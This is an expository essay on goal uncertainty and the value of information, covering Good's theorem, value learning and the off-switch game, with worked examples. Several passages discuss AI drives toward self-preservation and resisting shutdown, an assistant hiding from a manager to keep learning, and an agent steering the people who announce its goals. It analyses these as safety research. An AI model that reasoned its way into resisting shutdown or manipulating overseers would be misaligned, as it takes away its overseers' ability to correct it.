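# Why an agent uncertain about its goals might protect its ability to learn them

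## Uncertain goals and the reason to keep learning them

In decision theory, an agent is anything that chooses actions for the sake of their outcomes, such as a person, a firm or a chess program. In the standard account of how it should choose, the agent has a utility function, which assigns higher numbers to better outcomes, and a set of probabilities for how likely each outcome is given each action. An action's expected utility is the sum of its possible outcomes' utilities, each multiplied by its probability. The agent should take the action with the highest expected utility. On this account, the agent may know almost nothing about the world, but it knows its own utility function.

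An agent that is uncertain about its goals still has to learn what it should pursue, so it has a reason to preserve anything that could help it learn this. Some AI safety researchers hope that this reason will lead machines to accept correction from people. It could also lead a machine to resist anyone who tries to switch it off before it has finished learning.

Suppose an employer leaves a new assistant a message to arrange "the usual" for Friday, then boards a plane. This might mean lunch with clients or dinner with family, and the assistant can book only one. The assistant gives lunch a probability of 0.6 and dinner 0.4. If the right booking has a utility of 100 and the wrong one 0, booking lunch has an expected utility of 0.6 × 100 = 60 and booking dinner has 40, so an assistant who had to book immediately would choose lunch. But the employer lands in two hours and last year's diary is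 in a drawer, and either could settle the question. The assistant therefore has a reason to keep the phone charged and stop the cleaner from throwing out the diary, although nobody asked for this and a charged phone has no value in itself.

The assistant's problem is an example of goal uncertainty. An agent with uncertain goals assigns probabilities to several candidate utility functions and assumes that one of them is right, without knowing which. In a two-goal example without the restaurant, the agent's prior, meaning its starting probabilities, is 0.6 for goal 1 and 0.4 for goal 2. Act A scores 100 under goal 1 and 0 under goal 2, and act B scores the reverse.

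Uncertainty about its goals does not by itself change what an agent does. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) cites a well-known result about Markov decision processes, the usual mathematical model of an agent that acts step by step in a world that involves chance. If the agent can learn nothing more about its utilities, it can replace the candidates with their average and behave exactly as before. In the two-goal example, the average utility is 60 for A and 40 for B. An agent certain of those values would also do A, so no observer could tell the two agents apart. The forum post *Utility uncertainty vs. expected information gain* uses this result to correct the common intuition that an agent unsure of its goal will act cautiously until it knows more. The agent has that reason for caution only if it expects future observations to change its probabilities.

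### Hidden, vague and announced goals

An agent can fail to know its goal in three ways, and they do not support the argument equally well.

The goal may be a definite fact that the agent has not yet discovered. The employer has had the lunch in mind all along, but the assistant doesn't know what it is. *Superintelligence 21*, a reading-group guide to a chapter on how machines might learn values, compares this to wanting to help a friend without knowing what she needs. The helper follows a best guess while trying to learn more about her.

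The goal may instead be vague. Suppose the message had told the assistant to do "whatever is best for the firm", and nobody, including the employer, has worked out what that means. Thinking it through may then help more than asking the employer. People are often in this position about their own lives. The post *We Don’t Know Our Own Values, but Reward Bridges The Is-Ought Gap* collects familiar remarks, such as someone saying they tried a thing they thought they wanted and found it dull. It concludes that people hold a best guess at their own values and revise it on evidence. The post compares that guess to a map. If there are actual values for the map to match, a vague goal is really a hidden one that is hard to discover.

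A vague goal may have no settled answer for the agent to discover. London and Mohseni (2025), who study agents that refine their values, point out that the most compelling arguments for maximising expected utility presume a stable set of values. In their models of two parties bargaining over a shared gain, refinement tends to make both better off, and the refiners do better than naive maximisers. So an agent with a vague goal may well have a reason to protect its time to think. That reason is harder to quantify, because someone must first decide whether to measure the gain by the old values or the refined ones.

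The goal may also be undecided until somebody announces it. Suppose the employer has no preference about Friday and will pick something on landing, and whatever the employer picks becomes the goal. An assistant who finds dinners easier to book can then do well by coaxing the employer into saying "dinner". Armstrong (2015), in *Motivated Value Selection*, addresses this problem. An agent that will receive some of its values later has a reason, by its current values, to steer the process that supplies them. Armstrong works out when the problem arises for certain types of agent and constructs an "indifferent" agent that avoids it.

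The argument for protecting the means of learning is strongest when the goal is hidden, because a rigged answer is worthless. If the employer wants lunch and the assistant uses flattery to get the answer "dinner", the booking is still wrong. *Superintelligence 21* makes the same point about a machine whose owner occasionally calls its actions "friendly". A machine built to collect the word as a reward gains by tricking the owner into saying it, but one that treats the word as evidence of something else gains nothing, because the trick only makes the evidence less reliable. An agent with a hidden goal therefore has a reason to keep its sources honest as well as available, while an agent with an announced goal has a reason to keep them available and easy to influence. The two-goal example involves a hidden goal, because one of the two goals is already right.

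### What a settled agent protects, and what an uncertain one protects

The assistant looks after the phone only because doing so helps with the booking. A tendency to seek something because it helps with a goal is called an instrumental drive. *The Basic AI Drives* (Omohundro, 2008) opens with a robot programmed only to win at chess. Omohundro argues that, without special precautions, it will resist shutdown, copy itself onto other machines and take resources without regard for anyone's safety. He lists drives towards self-improvement, rational economic behaviour, self-protection, and acquiring resources and using them efficiently, as well as drives to protect the utility function from modification and the system that measures utility from corruption. He calls them drives because they will be present unless someone explicitly counteracts them.

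Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, dislikes the word "drive" because it suggests a felt urge. He notes that people don't have a "drive" to file a tax return, even though filing one helps with most of what they want. His own version of the idea, the instrumental convergence thesis, holds that some things raise the chance of success for a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations, so many intelligent agents will probably pursue them. He names five: self-preservation, goal-content integrity (keeping one's final goals as they are), cognitive enhancement, better technology and resources. He includes acquiring information under cognitive enhancement, but adds that an agent has no reason to want knowledge that is useless to it.

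The strength of these tendencies is disputed. Clark (2026), in *The Veto Variable*, reports an objection from the philosopher Gallow, who asks what an agent with randomly selected desires would do. Gallow finds that the agent would be biased towards keeping its present desires and towards choices that leave more choices open later, though not certain to do either, and finds no such bias towards survival. This counts against predictions about goals in general. It matters less for an agent already known to be uncertain of its goal and able to learn it, because we can infer from that agent's situation that a working sensor is useful to it, without surveying possible desires.

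Neither Omohundro's list nor Bostrom's has a separate entry for protecting the means of learning one's own goal. Omohundro comes nearest, since he expects self-improving systems to clarify their goals, but he then expects them to guard the clarified version. *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (Yudkowsky, 2001), a book-length design document from the Singularity Institute, had already explained why a system would do this. In its example, a machine is certain of its three top goals, G1, G2 and G3, and its programmers propose to delete G3. If the machine blocks the change, its future self will work for all three goals. If it permits the change, its future self will work for only two. By the machine's present standards the first future is better, so it blocks the change.

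Suppose the two-goal agent is in the same position, and a programmer it has reason to believe tells it that goal 1 was a mistake. The message is evidence about which goal is right, so the agent drops A and does B. If it had blocked the message, it would have done A and scored nothing. An agent sure of its goal protects that goal, whereas an uncertain agent protects its means of finding out which goal is right. Bostrom makes a related distinction about humans, who clearly want their *beliefs* about their final goals to change as they learn more about themselves, which is different from wanting the goals to change. Clark describes the contrast from the overseers' side. For an agent with a settled objective, the humans' power to revoke that objective is a lasting disadvantage, whatever the objective is. A truly uncertain agent has an incentive to preserve that power, under conditions on how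 well it judges and how rationally the humans act.

### Early statements of the argument

To keep a machine from blocking its programmers, Yudkowsky proposed that it treat its top goals as hypotheses about something outside itself, which he called "Friendliness". Under this scheme, which he named "external reference semantics", the machine treats what its programmers say as evidence. In his worked example, the machine is 90 per cent sure that an action is Friendly. A programmer's confirmation raises that probability to 99.86 per cent, while a denial lowers it to 0.10 per cent.

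He also derived the reason to keep learning, seven years before Omohundro's paper reached print. Suppose a plan has a 90 per cent chance of fitting the machine's current description of Friendliness, and the description has a 90 per cent chance of being correct. The plan then has an 81 per cent chance of actually being Friendly. In most decisions the doubt about the description makes no difference, because it lowers every option's chances alike. It does matter when one option would cut the machine off from further evidence about Friendliness. With that evidence, the machine could later pursue the missing 10 per cent, so losing the evidence is undesirable even though the machine does not yet know what the missing part contains.

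Dewey's *Learning What to Value* (2011) turned the idea into a rule of choice. The agent has a distribution over utility functions and a way of updating it on its history, meaning everything it has done and observed. As the post *Value learners & wireheading* explains the rule, the agent looks through every possible future history and weights each by how likely its action makes it and by the distribution over utility functions that would hold if that history came to pass. In symbols:

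value of action a = Σₕ P(h | a) × Σᵤ P(U | h) × U(h)

Here h runs over possible histories and U over candidate utility functions. The agent's wish to learn comes from the term P(U | h), the probability of each goal *after* the history, so designers don't have to add curiosity as an extra goal. In the two-goal example, a history in which the agent gets reliable information that goal 2 is right and then does B counts for 100, while one in which it does B without having heard anything counts for 40.

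The same term is the weak point, because the designer has to supply it. A commenter under *Utility uncertainty vs. expected information gain* objects that the link between observations and utility functions is arbitrary, "not a fact about the world", so nothing guarantees a correct one. If the designer's rule lets the programmer's statement settle the goal, no matter how the agent got the programmer to make it, then the goal is whatever the programmer announces, and the agent has a motive to tamper with the announcement. Yudkowsky warned in 2001 that unless the designer is very careful, the supposed goals become mere proxies for whichever signals can adjust them.

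The best-known illustration of the idea comes from Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*. Someone writes down a set of values, seals the paper in an envelope, and builds a machine whose final goal is to realise the values described in the envelope as fully as possible. The machine cannot at first know what is written on the paper, but it can form hypotheses and assign them probabilities. Its beliefs about the values can change, but its goal of realising whatever values that envelope contains stays fixed. The machine would therefore welcome a chance to read the paper, but it would have the same reason to oppose a programmer who wanted it to serve a different envelope as Yudkowsky's certain machine had to oppose the deletion of G3.

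A year earlier, in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013), Bostrom had applied this idea to humanity. If people are profoundly uncertain about their ultimate aims, he wrote, there is great option value (the worth of keeping choices open until one knows more) in preserving their ability to recognise value and steer the future accordingly. *The option value argument doesn’t work when it’s most needed* replies that long and careful reflection is far from the only possible outcome, and perhaps not the most likely. In the futures that worry people most, nobody careful is in control. So preserving the ability to learn is worth something only if whoever chooses later will use it, and this holds for machines too.

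### The premises, and a worry about the conclusion

The informal argument runs as follows.

1. The agent acts to score as well as it can expect to under the right utility function, whichever candidate that is.
2. It does not know which candidate is right, and the best act differs from one candidate to another.
3. Some information source, such as a sensor, a record or a person, can tell it more while it still has time to act on the answer.
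4. If the agent loses that source, or loses its own ability to read, remember and act on what the source provides, it must choose on worse information and expects a lower score.
5. The agent can make such a loss less likely at a cost smaller than the expected benefit.
6. Therefore the agent has an instrumental reason to protect its information sources, its sensors and memory, and its own continued operation.

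Premises 3 and 5 can easily be false. The diary may turn out to be blank, or the phone call may be more trouble than a wrong booking. Even when all five premises are true, they give only a reason, which other reasons can outweigh.

One worry about premise 4 is that it covers every way the agent could lose its ability to learn, including a flood in the server room and an engineer switching the machine off. Suppose the office manager tells the assistant to go home an hour before the plane lands. An assistant who cares only about getting Friday right now has a reason to stay, and perhaps to hide from the manager. But the manager may have heard from the employer that Friday is off, in which case the order is evidence about the goal and the assistant should go home. "The Off-Switch Game", by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, is based on the possibility that an order can be evidence of this kind.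 However, if the assistant expects to learn more from the phone call than from the order, the argument as it stands still favours staying.

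## Calculating what it is worth to learn the goal

The assistant needs to know what the phone call is worth to weigh it against the office manager's order to go home. The value of information is the expected gain from learning something before choosing, compared with choosing now. Decision theorists proved during the twentieth century that, under standard assumptions, an agent that can learn for free never expects to do worse by learning first. This holds whether the agent is unsure of its goal or of the facts. The gain can be small, however, and adding a single option can reduce it to zero.

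### Good's theorem

The best-known proof is in a three-page note that the statistician I. J. Good published in 1967, "On the Principle of Total Evidence". *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence* (Torsell, 2024) traces the note to a puzzle that the philosopher A. J. Ayer had posed ten years earlier. Someone is thinking of betting on a horse called Eclipse. The horse has one probability of winning given only that the champion jockey will ride it, and another given that and many other facts about the race. Ayer was attacking the view that a probability is a logical relation between a statement and some evidence. On that view both probabilities are correct, so it seems unable to explain why everyone would rather base the bet on the second.

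Good's answer was that a bettor who uses the further facts expects to do at least as well. Suppose an agent must choose one of several acts, A₁, A₂ and so on, without knowing which of several hypotheses, H₁, H₂ and so on, is true. Write uᵢⱼ for the utility of act Aⱼ if hypothesis Hᵢ is true. If the agent chooses now, it takes the act with the highest expected utility:

acting now = maxⱼ Σᵢ P(Hᵢ) × uᵢⱼ

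Alternatively, it can first carry out a free experiment with possible results E₁, E₂ and so on, then take the act that is best given the result. It does not yet know which result it will get, so it averages over them:

learning first = Σₖ P(Eₖ) × maxⱼ Σᵢ P(Hᵢ | Eₖ) × uᵢⱼ

Good's theorem is that the second quantity is never smaller than the first. To prove it, divide each act's expected utility into portions, one for each result the experiment could have. The portion of act Aⱼ that belongs to result Eₖ is

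g(k, j) = Σᵢ P(Hᵢ) × P(Eₖ | Hᵢ) × uᵢⱼ

Exactly one result will occur, so an act's portions add up to its expected utility, and acting now is worth maxⱼ Σₖ g(k, j). By Bayes' theorem, P(Eₖ) × P(Hᵢ | Eₖ) equals P(Hᵢ) × P(Eₖ | Hᵢ), so learning first is worth Σₖ maxⱼ g(k, j). An agent that learns first can pick the act with the largest portion for each result, while an agent that acts now must pick one act for all results. Learning first cannot have lower expected utility, because the agent could still pick that same act whatever the result.

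In *The Value of Knowledge*, Skyrms points out that the two formulas differ only in the order of summing and taking the maximum. He also lists the proof's assumptions, mainly that the agent is sure it will update correctly on the result and then choose the best act, and that the experiment itself changes nothing that matters. The theorem can fail if one of these assumptions is false.

### The forerunners

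Good claimed little originality. In *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (2025), Neth credits similar results to Janina Hosiasson (1931), David Blackwell (1951), Ronald Howard (1966), Leonard Savage and Frank Ramsey. Savage's version is in *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954), whose decision theory Good used.

Ramsey's version is probably the oldest. He died in January 1930 and left two manuscript pages on the value of knowledge, which Skyrms found in the Cambridge archives in 1986. Ramsey imagined a graph of the expected utility of the best available act against the probability of some proposition. He argued that the curve must sag between its two ends, because an agent sure of the answer can choose an act to suit it, while an uncertain agent has to settle for a less suitable one. An experiment moves the agent from its present probability to a higher or a lower one. The expected utility of experimenting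 is the height, at the present probability, of the straight line joining those two points on the curve. Because the curve sags, the line lies above it.

Hosiasson, a Polish logician, published her version in 1931 after a year in Cambridge. Her example is a card lying face down. Someone who knows only that it came from a full pack gives it a probability of 3/13 of being a court card (a jack, queen or king). Someone who also notices a mark on the back, and knows that a fifth of the marked cards are court cards, gives it 1/5. She wanted to know why the second figure satisfies people more, and answered with a series of bets. In her first argument, she assumes that the bettor's probabilities match the actual frequencies, and concludes that the better-informed bettor actually wins at least as much as the other. In her second, she drops that assumption and compares only expected winnings, which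 brings the argument close to Good's theorem. Torsell found that later writers who cited her paper had not discussed the connection.

### When the unknown is the goal

The examples of Ayer's horse, Hosiasson's card and Ramsey's proposition all involve uncertainty about facts, but the proof does not depend on what the hypotheses are about. It still holds if H₁ is "goal 1 is the right one" and H₂ is "goal 2 is the right one". In that case, uᵢⱼ is the score of act Aⱼ under goal i, and the experiment is a phone call or a look in the diary.

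It is sometimes hard to say which kind of uncertainty an agent has. The essay *Reinforcement learning with imperceptible rewards* describes a robot that must sort solid gold and solid silver balls into bins by weight. The robot can see each ball's colour and position but does not know which metal is heavier. One could say that it is missing a fact about metals, or that it does not know where its task requires it to put the gold balls. Under either description, it would run the same experiment, and the experiment would be worth the same.

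Economists and statisticians studied uncertain preferences long before anyone applied the idea to machines. In *Sequential Decision Making with Adaptive Utility*, Houlding (2008) credits Cyert and DeGroot with introducing the theory of "adaptive utility" in the 1970s and notes that it had received little attention since. The theory generalises the usual Bayesian account to a chooser whose preferences are uncertain at the start. Neth connects the theory to machines that don't know what a person wants and learn it from that person's responses.

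The change of subject adds one assumption. Savage's theorem, as Torsell states it, settles a person's utilities only up to the choice of zero and unit, much as temperature can be in Celsius or Fahrenheit. With a single utility function, the choice of unit does not matter, because the person would make the same choices on any such scale. But an agent with two candidate utility functions has to add a score under one to a score under the other, so it needs a common scale. The two-goal example simply assumes that the right act is worth 100 whichever goal is right.

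### Perfect and imperfect information

In the two-goal example, the agent gives goal 1 a probability of 0.6, so if it has to act now it does A, which is worth 60.

Suppose the employer is certain to answer the phone and say which booking was meant. The assistant expects to hear "lunch" with probability 0.6 and "dinner" with probability 0.4, and will book whichever it hears. The booking is right in both cases, so the expected score after asking is 0.6 × 100 + 0.4 × 100 = 100. Without the call it is 60, so the call is worth 40. No source of information about the goal can be worth more than that to this assistant, because the call already gives it perfect information.

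Most sources are less reliable. Suppose the agent has a sensor that reports one goal or the other and is right 80 per cent of the time, whichever goal is correct. The table divides each act's expected score into the parts used in the proof. For example, the first entry is the probability that goal 1 is correct and the sensor reports it, times the score: 0.6 × 0.8 × 100 = 48.

| | Sensor reports goal 1 | Sensor reports goal 2 | Total |
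|---|---|---|---|
| Do A regardless | 48 | 12 | 60 |
| Do B regardless | 8 | 32 | 40 |
| Do the better act after each report | 48 | 32 | 80 |

An agent without the sensor has to choose a row and can get at most 60. With the sensor it can take the larger number in each column, which gives 80, so the sensor is worth 20. On Ramsey's graph, a report of goal 1 would raise the agent's probability for goal 1 from 0.6 to about 0.86, and a report of goal 2 would lower it to about 0.27. The best acts at those two points are worth about 86 and 73, and the line between the points has a height of exactly 80 at 0.6.

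If the sensor is right only 60 per cent of the time, it is worth nothing. After a report of goal 1, the agent does A, as it would have done anyway. After a report of goal 2, the two goals are equally likely, because the report and the prior cancel out, so the agent gains nothing by switching to B. Between 60 and 100 per cent, each percentage point of accuracy adds one point to the expected score.

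This sensor also shows that Torsell's condition for a gain is slightly too broad. On his account, learning first is strictly better unless the set of best acts is the same after every result. Here the set changes from A alone to A and B together, but the agent gains nothing because A is in both sets. Information has no value whenever the same act is among the best after every possible result.

The sensor is worthless when its accuracy is between 40 and 60 per cent. Below 40 per cent it becomes useful again, provided the agent knows how inaccurate it is. If the sensor is right only 20 per cent of the time, the agent can do the opposite of what the report suggests and expect 80. In practice the danger is a sensor whose accuracy the agent has misjudged, because the calculation uses the accuracy the agent *believes* the sensor to have.

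Two sources can be valuable together even if neither is worth anything alone. Suppose the agent has two of the 60 per cent sensors, and their errors are independent. If both report goal 2, goal 2 becomes more likely than goal 1, at 0.6 to 0.4, and the agent switches to B. Otherwise it does A. This policy has an expected score of 64.8, so the pair is worth 4.8. An agent that valued its sensors one at a time could throw both away. With better sensors, the second adds less than the first. A second, independent 80 per cent sensor raises the expected score only from 80 to 83.2, because it usually confirms the first.

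The value of a source also depends on how sure the agent already is. If the agent gave goal 1 a probability of 0.9, perfect information would be worth only 10. The 80 per cent sensor would be worth nothing, because even after it reported goal 2, the agent would still give goal 1 a probability of about 0.69.

The value of information also depends on the common scale used to compare the goals. Suppose goal 2 is ten times as important as the example assumed, so that B scores 1,000 if goal 2 is right. If the agent must act at once, it now does B, which is worth 400. Perfect information raises this to 460, so it is worth 60. The value of the 80 per cent sensor falls from 20 to zero, even though its accuracy and the agent's probabilities are unchanged, because B is now the better act even after a report of goal 1. Good's theorem that the value of information is never negative holds on either scale,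 but a designer would have to settle the scale before working out how hard an agent would work to keep a sensor.

### When a compromise is available

So far the agent has had to bet on one goal or the other. Suppose the restaurant now lets the assistant hold both tables for a small fee. Holding both adds a third act, C, to the two-goal example, and it scores 95 whichever goal is right.

The agent is as uncertain as before, at 0.6 to 0.4, but it now has far less reason to learn more. Doing C at once has an expected score of 95. An agent that knew the right goal would choose A or B instead and score 100, so perfect information is now worth 5 rather than 40. The 80 per cent sensor is worth nothing, because the agent would do C whichever goal the sensor reported. A has an expected score of about 86 after a report of goal 1, and B has an expected score of about 73 after a report of goal 2, both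 less than C's 95.

| Source of information | Expected score with A and B only | Expected score with A, B and C |
|---|---|---|
| None | 60 | 95 |
| Sensor right 60% of the time | 60 | 95 |
| Sensor right 80% of the time | 80 | 95 |
| Sensor right 95% of the time | 95 | 95.95 |
| Perfect information | 100 | 100 |

With C available, a sensor is worth nothing unless its accuracy is above about 93 per cent. At 95 per cent it is worth just under one point. All of that value comes from reports of goal 1, which make the agent confident enough to do A, because the agent still does C after a report of goal 2.

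Uncertainty about its goal therefore does not by itself give an agent a strong reason to protect its sensors. The strength of the reason also depends on what the agent would do differently after each report, and how much better off it would be. If the compromise were weaker, the agent would still have some reason to protect the sensor. If C scored 75 under both goals, for example, the 80 per cent sensor would be worth 6, because the agent would still switch to A on a report of goal 1. If C scored 86 or more, the sensor would be worth nothing.

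### An agent that cannot learn more

An agent that can learn nothing more about its goal behaves like one certain of the averaged goal, and simple arithmetic shows why. The expected utility of an act is

Σᵢ P(Uᵢ) × Uᵢ(a)

where Uᵢ are the candidate utility functions. If the probabilities P(Uᵢ) will never change, this sum is a fixed number for each act. Call it Ū(a). A second agent, certain that its utility function is Ū, would assign every act the same value and so make the same choices. The argument extends to plans with many steps. The agent values each possible course of events by the same fixed average, and the chance of each course of events given the plan is the same for both agents.

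When A, B and C are all available, Ū assigns 60 to A, 40 to B and 95 to C. Both agents choose C, so even choosing a compromise is not evidence that an agent is uncertain about its goal.

Averaging works differently for an agent that can learn. The essay on imperceptible rewards defines a "perceived" reward, which is the expected value of the true reward given what the agent has observed so far. Replacing the true reward with the perceived one leaves the expected utility of every plan unchanged, even when the agent learns as it goes. But the average now depends on the observations, as it does in Dewey's rule of choice. The agent behaves as if it were certain of an odd goal, under which the same act is worth more if the agent is well informed before acting. An agent certain of an ordinary goal that concerned only the bookings would have no such interest in the phone.

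The essay also points out that averaging the goals does not preserve regret, the gap between an agent's expected score and that of a reference agent that knew the right goal from the start. If the two-goal agent cannot learn, it expects 60. The reference agent would get 100, so the regret is 40, which is also the value of perfect information. If the two goals are replaced with their average, the reference agent also pursues that average and does A for 60, so the regret is zero. Someone who checked the agent only against its averaged goal would conclude that it was doing as well as possible, and would not see that an agent able to learn the right goal could expect 40 more points.

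In some cases no experiment could recover those points. In one of the essay's examples, two states of the world carry different rewards but produce exactly the same observations, so the agent can never tell which hypothesis about its reward is correct, although the hypotheses call for different actions. The essay compares this to caring about a Flying Spaghetti Monster when the world looks the same whether or not it exists. It contrasts this with a donor in Dominica who pays for malaria prevention in Africa. She will probably never see the person she saves, but somebody could go and check, and she has a reason to want that done. An agent that can never tell which hypothesis is correct has no reason to protect any sensor for the sake of learning its goal, however uncertain it is. The same is true of a fully updated agent, which has taken in all the evidence it can get about its goal.

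### Goals that thinking makes clearer

The assistant told to do "whatever is best for the firm" may have nobody to ask, but it might still learn something by thinking. Skyrms shows that the theorem covers this kind of learning, which Good called "dynamic probability", where the agent works something out without any new observation. The proof requires the agent to trust the result of its thinking, but does not require a description of how it thinks. If the agent supposes that it will finish with a probability of 0.9 for some claim, then on that supposition its present probability for the claim should also be 0.9. Its present probability therefore equals the average of the probabilities it expects to end up with.

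London and Mohseni prove a similar theorem for values in *Learning the Value of Value Learning*. They treat an act as a bundle of more specific acts that the agent has not yet told apart. The agent refines an act A by thinking of a distinction that splits it into two versions, A₁ and A₂, and valuing each separately. Before refining, the agent does not know what the two values, u₁ and u₂, will be, or the probability q that A would turn out to be the first version if the agent did it without specifying further. But it has a probability distribution over all three, and the theorem places two conditions on that distribution.

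The first is the refinement reflection principle. The agent's present valuation of A must equal what it expects the two versions to be worth on average:

U(A) = E[q × u₁ + (1 − q) × u₂]

The second condition is refinement uncertainty, a positive probability that the two versions turn out to differ in value. Thinking first has strictly positive expected value if both conditions hold, both versions have some chance of occurring, and A is an act the agent would otherwise have chosen. This is Theorem 11 in one version of the paper and Theorem 4 in another.

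Suppose the assistant's best idea for the firm is a team day, which it values at 10. On reflection, it distinguishes a day planned by the staff from one planned by the managers, and values the first at 14 and the second at 6. If an unspecified team day is equally likely to be either, the average is still 10, so the reflection principle holds. But the assistant can now choose the version worth 14, a gain of 4 from reflecting. The same argument works for other values, because the larger of two numbers is at least as large as any weighted average of them, and strictly larger when they differ and both weights are positive.

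Good's theorem gives the same gain of 4. Suppose the assistant had seen both versions from the start and had two candidate goals, each with probability 0.5. Under one goal the staff's version is worth 14 and the managers' version 6, and under the other the values are reversed. Choosing now is worth 10, and learning the right goal first is worth 14. London and Mohseni remove the need for a complete list of options, so their agent need not have thought of the staff's version beforehand. But it must assign probabilities to the results of distinctions it has not yet drawn, which is a demanding requirement. A person might reasonably expect an hour's thought to turn something up without having any idea how good it will be.

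### Testing the two assumptions

The gain in this example comes from choosing between the versions. If the managers decide who plans the day and can't be persuaded otherwise, a team day is still worth 10 to the assistant however long it thinks. If the assistant could get the staff's version with probability 0.75, thinking would raise the value of a team day to 0.75 × 14 + 0.25 × 6 = 12, a gain of 2. The team day must also be an option the assistant might choose. If it already had another idea worth 20, learning whether the team day was worth 14 or 6 would gain it nothing, for the same reason that the 80 per cent sensor added nothing once C was available.

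The reflection principle also keeps an agent from counting expected changes in its values as gains or losses from thinking. Suppose the assistant expects that an hour of thought will leave it valuing the two versions at 24 and 16. It would then count a gain of 14, from 10 to 24. Only 4 of those points come from choosing the better version, and the other 10 come from an expected rise in how much it values team days of any kind. An agent that counted such rises would have a reason to seek out any experience that made it easier to please. If the assistant instead expected to value the versions at 6 and 2, it would count a loss of 4 and avoid thinking, even though thinking would still help it pick the better version. The reflection principle rules out both cases by requiring the assistant to value team days now as much as it expects to value them after thinking.

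London and Mohseni mostly assume no penalty for thinking, but they also consider a fixed penalty for each refinement. If each refinement gains less than the one before, the agent should keep refining while the next gain is at least as large as the penalty, and then stop. With successive gains of 4, 2 and 1 and a penalty of 1.5 each time, the agent should refine twice, for a net gain of 3. So an agent that values reflection does not necessarily want to reflect forever.

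Another of London and Mohseni's results concerns agents that lack a common scale for their values. They consider an agent committed to both compassion and honesty that cannot say how much of one is worth how much of the other. Suppose this agent has bad news for a colleague. Softening it scores 10 for compassion and 2 for honesty, and putting it bluntly scores 4 and 6. Choosing between these two options requires an exchange rate between the values. Now suppose that, on reflection, softening splits into two equally likely versions: telling the colleague everything, gently and in private, which scores 12 and 7, and dropping hints, which scores 8 and −3. Telling everything gently beats bluntness on both values, so the agent can choose it without an exchange rate. London and Mohseni prove only that this happens with positive probability, provided the agent does not rule such versions out beforehand.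 When no such version turns up, the agent still needs a common scale.

### Discovery and change

A person's values can change through reflection, but also through having a child, joining an army or falling in love. In *Transformative Experience* (2014), the philosopher L. A. Paul argues that the usual method of choosing fails for some experiences, because people cannot know beforehand what the experience will be like and it may change what they care about. If she is right, the agent in such cases has no sound basis for the distribution over future values that London and Mohseni's theorem requires. Even an agent that can supply the distribution has to ask whether it is about to discover its values or acquire new ones.

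Good's theorem applies only when learning is free, which, as Neth explains, requires that learning affect neither the agent's options nor its utility function. An agent with a hidden goal, as in Bostrom's envelope example, meets this condition because learning about the goal changes only the agent's probabilities.

A change to the agent's beliefs can satisfy the reflection principle without teaching the agent anything about which goal is right. Suppose a technician offers to draw a card from a pack of ten, six marked "goal 1" and four marked "goal 2", and rewire the two-goal agent to be certain of whichever goal he draws. On average, the agent's future probability for goal 1 will be 0.6, the same as it is now. After the rewiring, the agent will expect a score of 100, but the draw has nothing to do with which goal is right. Given the agent's current probabilities, the card will match the right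 goal with probability 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.52, so the expected score from accepting the offer is 52, which is 8 less than the expected score from acting at once.

Skyrms's condition does separate the card from the phone call, because it applies to each possible outcome and not just to their average. If the assistant supposes that the call will leave it certain of lunch, then lunch is certainly right, but if the two-goal agent supposes that the card will leave it certain of goal 1, goal 1 is still only 60 per cent likely to be right. An agent that wants to learn its goal should therefore ask, for each answer it might become convinced of, how likely that answer would then be to be right. It should avoid anything that would leave it more confident than that.

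London and Mohseni's principle concerns an average, so the same difficulty arises for values. Suppose the assistant values two versions of the team day at 10 each, and no amount of thought would change that. It then takes a pill that makes it prefer one version at random, valuing that one at 14 and the other at 6. Both conditions of the theorem hold and the formula gives a gain of 4, but by the values the assistant had before taking the pill, there is no gain. London and Mohseni mean refinement to uncover values the agent already has. The pill clearly does something else, but it still meets the theorem's conditions, so one has to know this on other grounds.

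Those grounds exist, at least in principle, when a goal is hidden, because there is a right answer that a process either tracks or does not. When a goal is vague and has no settled answer, it may be impossible to say whether an hour's reflection uncovered the agent's values or produced them. Richard Pettigrew's *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2019) offers a way to choose without settling that question, by giving some weight to the values a person holds at each time, past, present and future. If the assistant's values before and after the pill counted equally, the version it came to prefer would be worth 12, halfway between 10 and 14. The pill would then be worth 2, and different weights would put its value anywhere from 0 to 4.

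## Checking whether the agent would want the information at all

An agent that meets the assumptions of Good's theorem never expects to lose by learning. If it breaks one of them, it may expect to do better without a free sensor, and then it has no reason to protect that sensor for the sake of learning. There are five assumptions to check.

1. Learning is free.
2. Learning leaves the agent's options and their utilities unchanged.
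3. The agent's acts, including its decision to learn, do not alter what it is uncertain about.
4. The agent has precise probabilities and maximises expected utility.
5. The agent is certain that it will update by Bayes' rule, so that its new probability for any claim equals its old probability for that claim given the report, and that it will then choose the best act.

### Prices, options and onlookers

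The agent can easily account for anything it loses by gathering information. The 80 per cent sensor is worth 20 to the two-goal agent, so the agent should not read it if doing so means losing more than 20.

Waiting can do harm even when the information is free. Suppose the restaurant will give away the lunch table before the employer lands. Booking lunch now is worth 60, but an assistant who waits for the call can book only dinner, which is worth 40, so the call is worth −20. Learning can also change what an outcome is worth. Bradley and Steele's *Can Free Evidence Be Bad?* (2016) gives the example of a friend who offers to tell you the end of the novel you are reading. An agent that learns its goal from a person may also change that person's preferences by making proposals, a problem Neth mentions but sets aside. To find failures like these, one can compare the agent's options and their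 scores if it acts now with those if it acts after the report.

The second list should account for anyone who would act differently if the agent learned more. London and Mohseni note that the guarantee does not hold in games where a party's own actions change the probabilities of what it will face. Suppose the restaurant can charge 50 or 95 points for a table and wants to get as much as it can. It knows that an assistant who has not phoned the employer will pay at most 60, while one who has phoned will pay up to 100 for the right table.

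| | Price charged | Expected score before paying | Expected score after paying |
|---|---|---|---|
| No call | 50 | 60 | 10 |
| Call that the restaurant knows about | 95 | 100 | 5 |
| Call that the restaurant does not know about | 50 | 100 | 50 |

The same phone call is worth 40 in private and −5 in public, so the assistant would refuse to make it if the restaurant could see, but would make it in secret if it could. Whether an agent would want the information therefore depends on who can see it learning and what they would do in response.

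Learning in front of others can also help. London and Mohseni describe an arborist and a baker who both claim a rare orange and think any gain for one is a loss for the other. On reflection, they realize that the arborist mainly wants the seeds and the baker the rind, so they can divide the orange in a way that suits both.

### An agent that gives extra weight to the worst case

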